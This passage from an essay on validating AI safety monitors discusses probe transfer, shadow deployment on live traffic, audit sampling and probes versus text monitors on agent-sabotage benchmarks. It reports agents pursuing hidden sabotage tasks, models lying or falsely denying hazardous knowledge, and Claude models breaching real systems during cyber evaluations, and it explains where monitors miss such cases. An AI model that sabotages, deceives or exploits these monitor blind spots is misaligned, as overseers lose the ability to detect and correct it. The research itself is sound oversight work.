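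The researchers also tested transfer, but only for harmful requests. They trained probes on their own data and ran them, without further training, on 800 prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset with expert-defined categories of harm. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.873 and 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a baseline trained on the same data using only word frequencies. Both the safe and the unsafe prompts came from Aegis, so differences between datasets can't explain these scores. The probes had therefore learned something about harmful requests that transfers better than word frequencies do. Model responses to these prompts were not labelled, so the result doesn't extend to predicting unsafe answers.

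### From short prompts to very long ones

The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues tested whether probes that detect a real signal still work in a changed setting. The researchers trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, most of them short: 1,928 attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They tested them on nine sets of prompts, four harmless and five containing attacks. Two of these sets consisted of very long prompts, and the harmless prompts in them averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

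The researchers made the long prompts by adding public code to shorter requests. Of the 2,147 long attacks they built, 1,711 shared a request with the short training data, so they removed these to avoid testing the probes on requests they had been trained on. The ordinary short prompts also differed between stages, because the researchers set the threshold on general conversation and tested on coding requests.

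No probe in the table had seen a long prompt in training, except the one in the last row.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 maximums | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Sum of 10 maximums | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
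| Design found by automated search | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Average with learned weights, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because harmless tokens dilute the score of a harmful request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token of a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and an alarm goes off when the average is above 0. A prompt with 100 harmful tokens and 50 others averages 3, which sets off the alarm. If the same 100 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000, the average is −0.9993. That is almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt, so the alarm doesn't go off.

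Learned weights help, but enough other tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of any other token. In the short prompt, the harmful tokens then determine the result almost completely. In the long prompt, they have only a tenth of the total weight, so the weighted average is −0.4 and the probe still misses the attack.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but a single high-scoring token can set off the alarm, and a longer prompt has more chances to contain one. Suppose 0.1% of harmless 500-token prompts contain a token above the threshold. If tokens were independent, each would have about a two-in-a-million chance of exceeding it. By the formula for repeated checks, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would then have an 83% chance of a false alarm. Real tokens aren't independent, so the false-alarm rate should rise more slowly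 than this, but it still rises with prompt length.

Probes that use maximums can flag far less than the 82% in the table, though. The probe with that figure had 20 "heads", each scoring the tokens in its own way, and it added up the highest score from each. The version with ten heads flagged 7.76%. Results for several of the maximum-based designs also varied greatly between training runs. The researchers used validation data to pick the best of 100 runs, but that data had no long prompts, so they could still have picked a run that would do very badly on them.

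For further work, Kramár and colleagues chose a design that computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. The rest of the file doesn't dilute a short harmful passage, and one odd token usually has less effect than it would if the design took the maximum over single tokens. False alarms still rise with length, from 0.7% on short ordinary prompts to 1.23% on long ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and produced the other successful one. Its feedback included some long prompts, so this result is weaker evidence that a design chosen using only short prompts would work on long ones.

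Training on long prompts gave the best balance of the two errors, but took 22 times the resources. The ten-token design's success shows that the signal was already present and that the earlier probes lost it when they combined the tokens. But a design that works on one kind of unfamiliar data may not work on another. The ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and the probe trained on long prompts missed 29%.

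Testing on data similar to the training data would not have revealed any of this. On 12 public datasets with no such change between training and testing, the probe with learned weights was among the best designs, with a median AUROC of 0.975.

The error weights described earlier count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which also affects how the probes rank. The plain average missed nearly every long attack and the probe using 20 maximums caught them all, yet the plain average had the lower weighted test error, 6.18% compared with 38.14%. That ranking makes sense for a service with few attackers and many users. When the researchers lowered the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1, the ten-token probe's threshold rose, so it missed 9.96% of long attacks instead of 3.03% and flagged 0.37% of long harmless prompts instead of 1.23%.

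More varied training data doesn't always solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested probes on requests that mix English with another language, and the average AUROC was 0.503, no better than chance. After they retrained the probes on ten languages, it was 0.497. Scores were close to chance even on the items listed as English, so a lack of foreign-language training data can't be the whole explanation.

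### Different kinds of deception

A deception probe may also be used on kinds of lies that its training data didn't include. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tests this on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets. The baseline probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe, which uses general instructions to be honest or deceptive. The researchers also trained probes with more specific instructions, such as to conceal something, exaggerate, or lie under pressure.

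| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The researchers chose the single probe using a small number of examples from three of the ten datasets, and tested it on other examples. They chose the specialised probes after seeing the test results. Keeping the best of many probes on a dataset produces some improvement by luck, so the gain of 0.108 is an upper bound.

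Two further checks suggest that the gain isn't all luck. In one, the researchers chose the best specialised probe on half of a dataset and ranked all of them on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In the other, they generated new test sets for 16 types of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should match each one. The matching probe beat the baseline in 12 of the 16 cases, but was among the three best probes in only eight. Some probes with quite different instructions gave very similar scores, so the probes may detect fewer distinct signals than there are named types of deception.

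The gains were also uneven. On one dataset, where the model is told to convince someone of something false, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.984 and the best specialised probe had 0.985. On a set of lies told under pressure, the baseline had 0.374, which is worse than chance, and a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure had 0.697.

The researchers recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and use probes that match. This is sensible, but the matched probes would still be weak. On the bell-curve model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.797 would catch about 12% of deceptive cases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5% for the baseline, whose AUROC is 0.689. An operator who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect could run all 16 probes and raise an alarm when any of them fires. If each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, the combined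 rate would be 15%. Because the probes' scores are correlated, the actual rate would probably be lower, but each added probe would also help less.

The ranking can even reverse from one kind of lie to another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained probes on a general collection of lies and tested them on cases where a model denies knowing how to do something hazardous. Five types of probe on Mistral Small had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually scored the lies below the honest answers. Flipping the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.12 into 0.88, but an operator would need labelled examples from the new setting to know to flip them. With an alarm at any score above 0.5, one of these probes caught 99% of lies in a game where the model has to convince the user of something false, but caught none of the false denials.

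Combining several kinds of lie in the training data didn't solve this. The researchers compared training on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations alone with training on all three, and the mixture was not the best on any test set.

In both studies, probes trained on part of a test dataset did far better on the rest of it. Their AUROCs were at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, and about 0.95 for the denials in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, where the probe read the activations after a follow-up question. The model may represent each kind of lie clearly but differently, or each dataset may have its own shortcut, like Li and colleagues' item numbers. We would expect high scores within a dataset in either case, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

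### Changing where the probe reads

There is some direct evidence that the signal itself varies between datasets. After the user's text, David and Fomin added a short instruction to classify the input, and had the probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the model's reply to the user doesn't change. They tested this on three models, always on datasets the probe had not been trained on.

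Telling Llama to label the input "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC by 0.038. Telling it to label the input "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, raised the average by 0.036. Adding an unrelated fact about the ocean had no effect. The gain therefore seems to come from preparing the model to classify, whatever the categories are.

David and Fomin offer an explanation based on Gemma. Without the instruction, attacks from different datasets lay in different directions in the activations, and a probe trained on some sources had an AUROC of 0.74 on another. With the instruction, the directions lined up better and the AUROC rose to 0.93. On Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction, so there was less to gain. If this explanation is right, some failures to transfer come from reading the activations at a poor place. David and Fomin do not claim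 that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

An average over datasets can hide large changes in both directions. On Llama, a request to read the message carefully lowered the mean AUROC by only 0.004, but the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on one dataset and rose on others.

### Controls for a transfer test

The basic control is to hold out whole datasets and keep them out of every decision, including the choice of layer, training run, threshold and instruction, as the Gemini results show. All copies and close variants of a request have to stay on the same side of the split. Ideally, each held-out dataset should contain both bad and harmless cases from the same source. David and Fomin compared the attacks in each dataset with a common pool of harmless prompts. This makes the results comparable across datasets, but differences in format between the attacks and the pool could raise or lower the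 score.

The harmless test cases need to include difficult ones, which for misuse monitors are legitimate questions about security. The ten-token Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, but 6.7% of short security questions and 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. Deception probes need to be tested on honest text that resembles deception. The baseline in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer from a model told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. These difficult cases need their own false positive rate because, as with spectrum bias in medicine, error rates depend on which cases are tested.

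Simple baselines show how much a probe adds beyond the surface features of the text. At a minimum, they should cover length, word frequencies, and any numbering or formatting that differs between the groups. They should be trained on the same data as the probe and tested on the same held-out datasets. If a baseline matches the probe on familiar data but does much worse on new data, as word frequencies did on Aegis, that is evidence that the probe has learned more than vocabulary. If the baseline does about as well as the probe on every dataset, there is little reason to read activations.

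When a probe fails on a new dataset, it is useful to train a fresh one on part of that dataset. If the fresh probe also fails, the activations at that layer may not contain the information in a form this kind of probe can use. If it succeeds, researchers still have to rule out that it learned a new shortcut, for example with the single-fact edits described earlier.

The number of datasets matters more than the number of transcripts, because a thousand examples from one source test only once whether a probe transfers to a new source. David and Fomin had nine datasets containing attacks. Even if a probe passed on all nine, and future sources resembled them as a group, the upper 95% limit on the share of new sources where it fails would be 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or 28%.

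## What would a prospective test on live traffic look like?

A prospective test measures a monitor's errors on live traffic, which held-out datasets can only approximate. The operator finishes the monitor first, then tests it on transcripts that arise afterwards. This usually means shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores live traffic and records its alarms, but the alarms trigger no action. It corresponds to the step from testing stored samples to screening people in the phases of cancer research described earlier.

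### Setting up a shadow test

Before the test starts, the operator has to freeze the probe, the threshold and the model that the probe reads. Shire and Kim found that a model update can multiply the false alarms at an unchanged threshold, so a test that spans an update measures two different monitors. An operator who moves the threshold after seeing the first week's alarms has to leave that week out of the results.

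The analysis plan also has to be final. It specifies what counts as a bad transcript, whether the unit of analysis is a reply, a session or a user, how many transcripts reviewers will label, and which error rates are acceptable. Suppose reviewers read 500 flagged transcripts, confirm 50 as bad and can't decide about another 40. The predictive value is 10% if the undecided ones count as harmless and 18% if they count as bad. Either rule is defensible only if the operator chooses it before seeing the results.

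The monitor then scores every transcript for a set period. An operator could instead store the traffic and score it later, as PRoBE does with blood samples, but a live run also tests the software around the monitor. While developing *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers found that bugs in the software around a classifier could let harmful requests through even when the classifier worked correctly.

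A live test also has to count the transcripts that received no score. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges that roughly 50,000 people produced on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so a search for alarms from these platforms would have found none. Comparing the number of scored transcripts with the number the service handled would reveal such a gap.

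Reviewers label all the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the unflagged ones. They should receive the transcripts shuffled together, without the scores. They also need to see what happened after each flag. Shadow deployment makes this possible because the conversation continues. If the monitor blocked the conversation instead, nobody would learn whether the model was about to refuse anyway.

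Shadow deployment can't show how users will reword their requests once alarms lead to refusals, so a misuse monitor's sensitivity to determined users will probably be lower in service than in the test. The operator also needs to decide beforehand what reviewers should do if they find something dangerous. Existing safeguards should stay on during the test, and the operator should record any account closures that reviewers request, because closing an account removes later cases from the traffic.

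### A month of production traffic

The closest published example is the shadow deployment of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a system meant to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's score (45%).

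Anthropic ran the system on production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. If the probe had blocked exchanges by itself at that threshold, it would have blocked about 110 times as many as the full system flagged.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier system that Anthropic described in 2025. Its other figures make the improvement look smaller:

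| System | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|
| Earlier system, as first reported | 0.38% |
| Earlier system, as rebuilt for the comparison | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads request and reply together | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 0.050% |

The final system refuses about a third less than the rebuilt version of the earlier system and slightly more than the two intermediate systems. Its main advantage over the intermediate systems is that it needs less extra computation. It needs 3.5% of the extra computation the earlier system needed, whereas the two-stage system without a probe needs 27.8%. These figures come from the first week after each system's deployment, so differences in traffic may explain some of the differences in refusals. Running two systems in shadow on the same transcripts would avoid this problem.

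Testing on live traffic is worthwhile because two monitors that flag the same share of a public dataset may flag different shares of real traffic. The researchers had set both the rebuilt system and the single classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

### What a flag rate leaves open

With π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and α for the false positive rate, as before, the flag rate f is

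f = πs + (1 − π)α.

False alarms can't outnumber all alarms, so the false positive rate α is at most f/(1 − π), where f is the flag rate and π is the fraction of transcripts that are bad. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad and the flag rate is 0.05%, the false positive rate is at most 0.050005%, so the system would wrongly interrupt no more than about one harmless exchange in 2,000.

The flag rate reveals almost nothing about sensitivity or predictive value. Each of these three monitors flags 500 of a million transcripts, of which 100 are bad:

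| Bad transcripts caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 100% | 20% |
| 50 | 450 | 50% | 10% |
| 0 | 500 | 0% | 0% |

Estimating the predictive value takes fairly little work, because reviewers only have to read the flagged transcripts. If 50 of 500 are bad, the estimate is 10%, give or take 2.6 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't report how many of its flagged exchanges were truly harmful. Its evidence about misses comes from paid testers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past the system. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that answered more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful exchanges in ordinary traffic that the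 system catches.

### Reports that count both alarms and confirmed cases

Later in 2026, Anthropic published both numbers for a different kind of search. Its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations after being told they had no internet access. To look for more cases, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about, or one per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and no others as serious.

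This scan searched stored text rather than testing a probe prospectively, but it shows how little we can learn about missed incidents from such counts. Finding all four known incidents is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 47%, even if those four are typical of all incidents. They may not be, because the company already knew about them when it ran the search. The company did not review the 472 million transcripts that the scan didn't flag.

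SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic found three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts that it believed involved internet access. That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Any sensitivity calculated from the first three alone would have been too high.

OpenAI tested new monitoring for long-running agents by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Replays are a sensible check before switching a model back on, but they can cover only known failures. OpenAI's overview of its internal monitoring lists audits of current internal traffic separately from tests on recorded incidents and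 simulated attacks. Such audits can also find failures nobody knew to look for.

### The misses that nobody looks for

Suppose a monitor flags 500 of a million transcripts. Reviewers read all 500 and confirm 50 as bad. They also read a random 10,000 of the 999,500 unflagged transcripts and find nothing bad. The monitor caught every known bad transcript, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

By the rule of three, however, up to 3 in 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts could still be bad. That is about 300 transcripts, and sensitivity could be as low as

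50 / (50 + 300) = 14%.

This is the verification bias that PRoBE guards against, and it also distorts the false positive rate. The monitor had flagged 450 of the 10,450 transcripts that reviewers found harmless, or 4.3%. But reviewers read every flagged transcript and only 1% of the others, so the 10,000 unflagged harmless transcripts they found represent about a million. Among all the harmless transcripts, the false positive rate is about 0.045%.

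Reading more of the unflagged transcripts narrows the range slowly:

| Unflagged transcripts read, none bad | Bad transcripts that could remain | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | about 300 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 28 | 64% |
| 393,000 | 5 | 91% |

Finding one bad transcript among the 10,000 would suggest that the monitor had missed about 100, for a sensitivity of 33%. That estimate would be very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 8% to 95%.

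Each transcript in the sample represents about 100 others, so if a reviewer wrongly labels one harmless transcript as bad, the estimate rises by about 100 misses. Experts therefore have to reread every unflagged transcript that a reviewer labels as bad.

### How many true cases a test needs

To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a test needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / m²

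true cases. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five points, that is 138. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, reviewers would have to label about 1.4 million transcripts to find that many. At a minute each, this is 23,000 hours of reading, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. A margin of two points would take 864 cases and 8.6 million transcripts.

The operator needs to find true cases without labelling every transcript. Running the shadow test for longer wouldn't solve this problem, since a large service might handle 1.4 million transcripts very quickly.

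### Reading more of the suspicious transcripts

If the monitor works at all, the bad transcripts it misses will often have scores just below the threshold. Reviewers can therefore read a larger share of the transcripts in that range, then correct for this by giving each transcript a weight equal to the number it stands for. Here is an invented example with the same amount of reading as before:

| Score | Transcripts | Read | Bad ones found | Weight | Estimated bad |
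|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Just below the threshold | 9,500 | 5,000 | 20 | 1.9 | 38 |
| Lower | 990,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 198 | 0 |

The estimated sensitivity is 50/88, or 57%. Without the weights it would be 50/70, or 71%, which is too high. If the estimated 38 missed transcripts were the only ones, a simple random sample of 10,000 unflagged transcripts would have a 68% chance of containing none of them. Reading more transcripts near the threshold revealed 20 missed ones.

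The worst case, though, is worse than before, because reviewers read only 5,000 of the 990,000 low-scoring transcripts. Up to 594 of the 990,000 could be bad, and sensitivity could be as low as 7%. Stratified sampling gives a better estimate of how many bad transcripts score just below the threshold, but it can't rule out a kind of bad transcript that the monitor scores as ordinary, which is arguably the more worrying kind of miss for an internal monitor.

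A partial answer is to also use a second signal to choose which transcripts to read, such as a text monitor or users' reactions. OpenAI has had reasoning models search conversations for signs that the assistant failed the user, even when the user hadn't noticed anything wrong. If a method like this leads reviewers to 40 confirmed cases of deception, and the monitor being tested had flagged 30 of them, that suggests a sensitivity of 75%, give or take 13 points. The estimate holds only if the method is as likely to find a case the monitor missed as one it caught. If both work best on blatant lies, 75% is too high. The method is also unlikely to help much with misuse, because a user who gets working malware has no reason to complain.

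Every transcript needs some chance of selection, whatever signals the operator uses. If reviewers never read transcripts that look harmless on both signals, no weighting can correct for what those transcripts contain.

### Planting known cases

Operators can also add bad transcripts to the traffic. With 138 planted cases, they could measure sensitivity to within five percentage points, with a tiny fraction of the work of finding natural ones. Planted cases also test the whole system if operators send some through every route to the model. A single planted request on the feedback platforms where Anthropic's classifiers weren't running would probably have revealed the problem.

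Planted cases can also test the reviewers. Someone who reads thousands of harmless transcripts may start to overlook bad ones. If reviewers catch only eight in ten of the planted cases they read, they probably miss natural ones too, and the audit's estimate of the monitor's misses will be too low.

However, the result applies only to the kinds of case someone thought to plant. A monitor might catch 95% of the planted attacks but only 40% of the real ones. One check is to compare the scores of planted cases with those of natural cases found through the random audit or users' reactions. If the planted cases score much higher, they are too easy. Comparing them with natural cases the monitor flagged would be misleading, because those all have high scores by definition.

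Test cases of deception are harder to plant in live traffic than test cases of misuse, because an operator can send the real model a harmful request but can't make it lie spontaneously. Operators can substitute prompted lies, lies copied from another model, or model organisms, but all three have the weaknesses described earlier.

### Pooling results between developers

If five developers each had 28 confirmed cases, their 140 cases would be enough to estimate an average sensitivity of 90% to within five points. But each monitor reads the activations of a different model, so the average may not describe any of them. Suppose the true sensitivities are 98%, 95%, 92%, 90% and 75%, which average 90%. The pooled figure would hide the weak monitor, and its developer's own data might not reveal the weakness clearly either, because 28 cases leave a margin of about 11 points or more.

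Pooling is more promising for information that doesn't depend on a particular model's activations. Developers could share labelling rules, descriptions of confirmed cases and estimates of how often a kind of misuse occurs. To help estimate the sensitivity of a common monitor design, each developer could publish how many transcripts fell in each score range, how many of those were read and how many were confirmed as bad, without sharing the transcripts. The estimates would be comparable only if all developers used the same definition of a bad transcript.

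### Estimating the base rate from alarms

Epidemiologists often estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test by correcting for the test's errors. Rearranging the formula for the flag rate gives

π = (f − α) / (s − α).

Correcting the flag rate for the monitor's errors works well when the behaviour is fairly common. Suppose a monitor for knowing falsehoods has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it flags 5.5% of an agent's reports. The corrected base rate is 5.1%. If the false positive rate were really 1.5%, the estimate would fall only to 4.5%.

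For rare behaviour, the correction is nearly useless. With a flag rate of 0.05% and a sensitivity of 90%, the estimate is 56 bad transcripts per million if the false positive rate is 0.045%, 111 if it is 0.040%, and 11 if it is 0.049%. To measure a false positive rate of 0.045% to within 0.005 percentage points, reviewers would need about 690,000 harmless transcripts. The formula also requires the sensitivity on natural cases, which the operator was trying to find out. Halving the sensitivity roughly doubles the estimated base rate.

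The labels from the shadow test provide a simpler estimate of how many transcripts are bad. In the earlier example, reviewers confirmed 50 bad transcripts and could not rule out another 300, so between 50 and 350 transcripts per million are bad. This range is wide, but it requires no assumption about the monitor's sensitivity.

### Who gets to read the transcripts?

A random audit mostly means reading the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. A flag gives reviewers some reason to read a transcript. They have no comparable justification for reading unflagged transcripts, but they need to read them to estimate the monitor's sensitivity.

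A language model could read the sample first, as Claude did with the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search. If it sent 1% of the 10,000 unflagged transcripts to human reviewers, they would read only 100. But the audit would also miss any bad transcripts the model missed. If the model recognised 80% of bad transcripts, finding none in the sample would be consistent with the monitor having missed up to 375 cases instead of 300, and the monitor's lowest plausible sensitivity would fall from 14% to 12%.

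Removing names and other personal details is another option, and the harmless data that Kramár and colleagues used include user traffic treated this way. This should do little harm when reviewers judge only the request, but if they have to decide whether the person asking is a security tester or a criminal, the personal details may be the only evidence.

Some customers may have contracts that prevent the operator from storing or reading their traffic. If these customers produce 30% of the traffic, an audit of the other 70% can't put any limit on what the monitor misses in theirs, and someone planning misuse has a reason to prefer that kind of account. Asking users for permission has a similar flaw, since people with something to hide are unlikely to agree. An AI company's own agents raise fewer of these problems, so their traffic is probably the easiest to audit fully first.

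## Does the monitor add to existing checks and improve outcomes?

An accurate monitor may still prevent no harm, because other checks may catch the same cases or reviewers may act on its alarms too late. In the NHS-Galleri trial, the large study mentioned earlier, a cancer blood test did well on accuracy but fell short on outcomes.

About 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England gave three blood samples, roughly a year apart. The researchers randomly chose half of them and tested their samples with Galleri, a test that looks for signs of more than 50 types of cancer in fragments of DNA. Both groups kept their usual NHS screening. The team presented the results in May 2026, and the first journal papers followed in September (Gibbs, 2026, *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*).

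The test was about as accurate as earlier studies had suggested. GRAIL (2026), which makes the test, reported a specificity of 99.55% and a positive predictive value of 52.0%. The test's sensitivity for cancers diagnosed within a year of a sample was 30.7% overall and 54.7% for the 12 deadly types the trial focused on. The predictive value is high partly because cancer is fairly common at this age. GRAIL's figures imply that about 1.5% of samples came from people diagnosed within a year. At the running example's base rate of one in 10,000, the same error rates would give a predictive value of 0.7%.

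According to ecancer's *ASCO 2026* (2026), screening also found 1,173 cancers in the Galleri group and 290 in the control group, a difference of 883. But the total number of cancers, including those found in other ways, differed by only 237 (3,637 compared with 3,400). Doctors would therefore probably have diagnosed the other 646 anyway before the follow-up ended, for instance because of symptoms. Finding them sooner could still help, which is why the trial's main outcome was how advanced the cancers were.

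### The main outcome and the argument over stage IV

The researchers had hoped to reduce the combined number of stage III and IV diagnoses for the 12 deadly cancer types. The table shows the diagnosis rate in the Galleri group divided by the rate in the control group, with 95% intervals. A ratio below 1 favours the test.

| Screening round | Stages III and IV combined | Stage IV alone |
|---|---|---|
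| All three | 1.03 (0.92–1.14) | 0.86 (0.744–0.998) |
| First | 1.19 (0.98–1.43) | 0.91 (0.71–1.18) |
| Second | 0.95 (0.77–1.17) | 0.78 (0.57–1.06) |
| Third | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) | 0.74 (0.57–0.95) |

The trial missed its main goal, but stage IV diagnoses fell by 14% overall and by 26% in the third round. Swanton, one of the chief investigators, considers this clinically meaningful because the outlook at stage IV is much worse. Kumar, GRAIL's chief scientific officer, attributes the extra stage III cases partly to cancers that would otherwise have reached stage IV, and partly to doctors not yet having found similar cancers in the control group. He expects more of those to appear with longer follow-up.

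Outside experts disagreed about how much weight to give this. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*, Houlston, of the Institute of Cancer Research, calls the explanation for stage III speculative and objects that GRAIL's announcement led with a secondary result. Rosenfeld, whose university has ties to the trial, finds the trend over the three rounds exciting but warns against changing the criteria for success after seeing the data. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, quotes the editorial published alongside the main paper as giving "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test is ready for population-wide screening.

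The investigators' argument about the combined outcome has merit, because finding a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV leaves the combined count unchanged even though the patient may benefit. They had also named stage IV as a secondary outcome in advance. But the overall confidence interval for stage IV only just excludes 1, and GRAIL calls the result "nominally" significant. Even a clear fall in stage IV cancers wouldn't prove that people live longer, because finding a cancer earlier lengthens the time between diagnosis and death whether or not treatment helps. The NHS-Galleri team plans to study deaths, anxiety after a positive result, the effect on NHS services and value for money.

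The trial's effect on services also matters for patients outside it. A study described by epocrates, a medical information service, linked the trial to modest delays in cancer diagnosis, possibly because following up positive results used scarce diagnostic capacity.

### A probe's advantage depends on what it is compared with

The existing check is often a text monitor, and Li and colleagues found that a probe's advantage depends heavily on which text monitor it is compared with. In the scenario where they made requests look like either a test or ordinary use, their probes beat a refusal detector by 0.40 AUROC. That detector was a weak baseline because it only searched the model's reply for 16 patterns typical of refusals.

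They then compared the probes with language models trained to judge safety. One comparison used the highest score from any of three judges, and the other used only the judge that did best.

| What the detector has to identify | Probe | Highest of three judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.965 |
| Unsafe answers | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.842 |

The probe scored 0.018 higher than the best single judge on requests and 0.010 lower on answers. The researchers chose both the probe and the judge after seeing the results, and they give no intervals for these differences, so neither is clearly better. These tests also used the data with the item-number shortcut, so even the probe's small lead on requests may be overstated.

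Taking the highest score from three judges was worse at detecting harmful requests than using the best judge alone. With this method, one judge's false alarm is enough to rank a harmless request near the top. Adding a monitor can therefore make detection worse if the operator combines the scores badly.

### Probes and text monitors on agent sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues report a stronger result for probes. They gave AI agents an ordinary task in a simulated workplace and, in half the runs, a hidden side task as well. The main test used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for this kind of sabotage, with 700 runs per agent. After each step, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the activations twice, once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes". The probe's output was the difference between the two scores. The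 researchers tested how well the detectors distinguished steps at or after the start of the side task from all other steps.

The text monitors were language models that read the user's task and everything the agent had visibly done, including its tool calls and most of their results, and then gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100. They didn't see the agent's reasoning or the system prompt containing the secret instruction. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor. On BashArena, a larger set of tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

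Probes and text monitors differ more in sensitivity, and neither is consistently better. This table compares the best probe for each agent on SHADE-Arena with the commercial text monitor that did best at a 5% false positive rate.

| Agent | Detector | Sensitivity at 1% false positives | Sensitivity at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Best probe | 73% | 94% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | no usable threshold | 77% |
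| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Best probe | 46% | 79% |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | no usable threshold | 89% |
| Kimi K3 | Best probe | 65% | 89% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 65% | 92% |

At 5%, the text monitor did better on two of the three agents. At 1%, two of the text monitors had no usable threshold, but the reasons were partly technical. Sol gave the maximum score to many harmless steps, so no threshold could separate them from the worst ones. The provider's safety filter refused some requests to Claude models, and the researchers counted these refusals as maximum suspicion. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of the Qwen agent's sabotage steps and about 5% of its harmless ones. A company that monitors its agents with its own model could presumably avoid such refusals. The fairest evidence for the probe is probably the comparison with Kimi K3, an open-weights model that refused nothing on SHADE-Arena. At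 1%, the best probe still caught at least 25 percentage points more of the Qwen agent's sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did.

However, the probe may have had an advantage over the text monitors. It read the activations of an agent that apparently still had the secret instruction in its context, while the text monitors had to infer sabotage from behaviour. An agent that decides on sabotage by itself has no such instruction in its context, so the probe may not have this advantage.

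The wording of the question also affected the probes' performance. For BashArena, the researchers asked "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" because the more general question gave too many false alarms on long runs. The specific question raised the probes' AUROCs on the Qwen agent by 0.03 to 0.06. The best probe beat Claude Haiku 5.5 there by only 0.004, so it would have lost on AUROC with the general question. However, at a 1% false positive rate, the probe's sensitivity was 73%, compared with Haiku's 35%.

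Hollinsworth and colleagues left the agent's reasoning out of the text monitors' input because they expect future models' reasoning to become less informative. The test is sensible for that case. But they note that some current monitors read the reasoning, and an operator who already uses one needs to know what a probe would add to it.

### How much a second monitor can add

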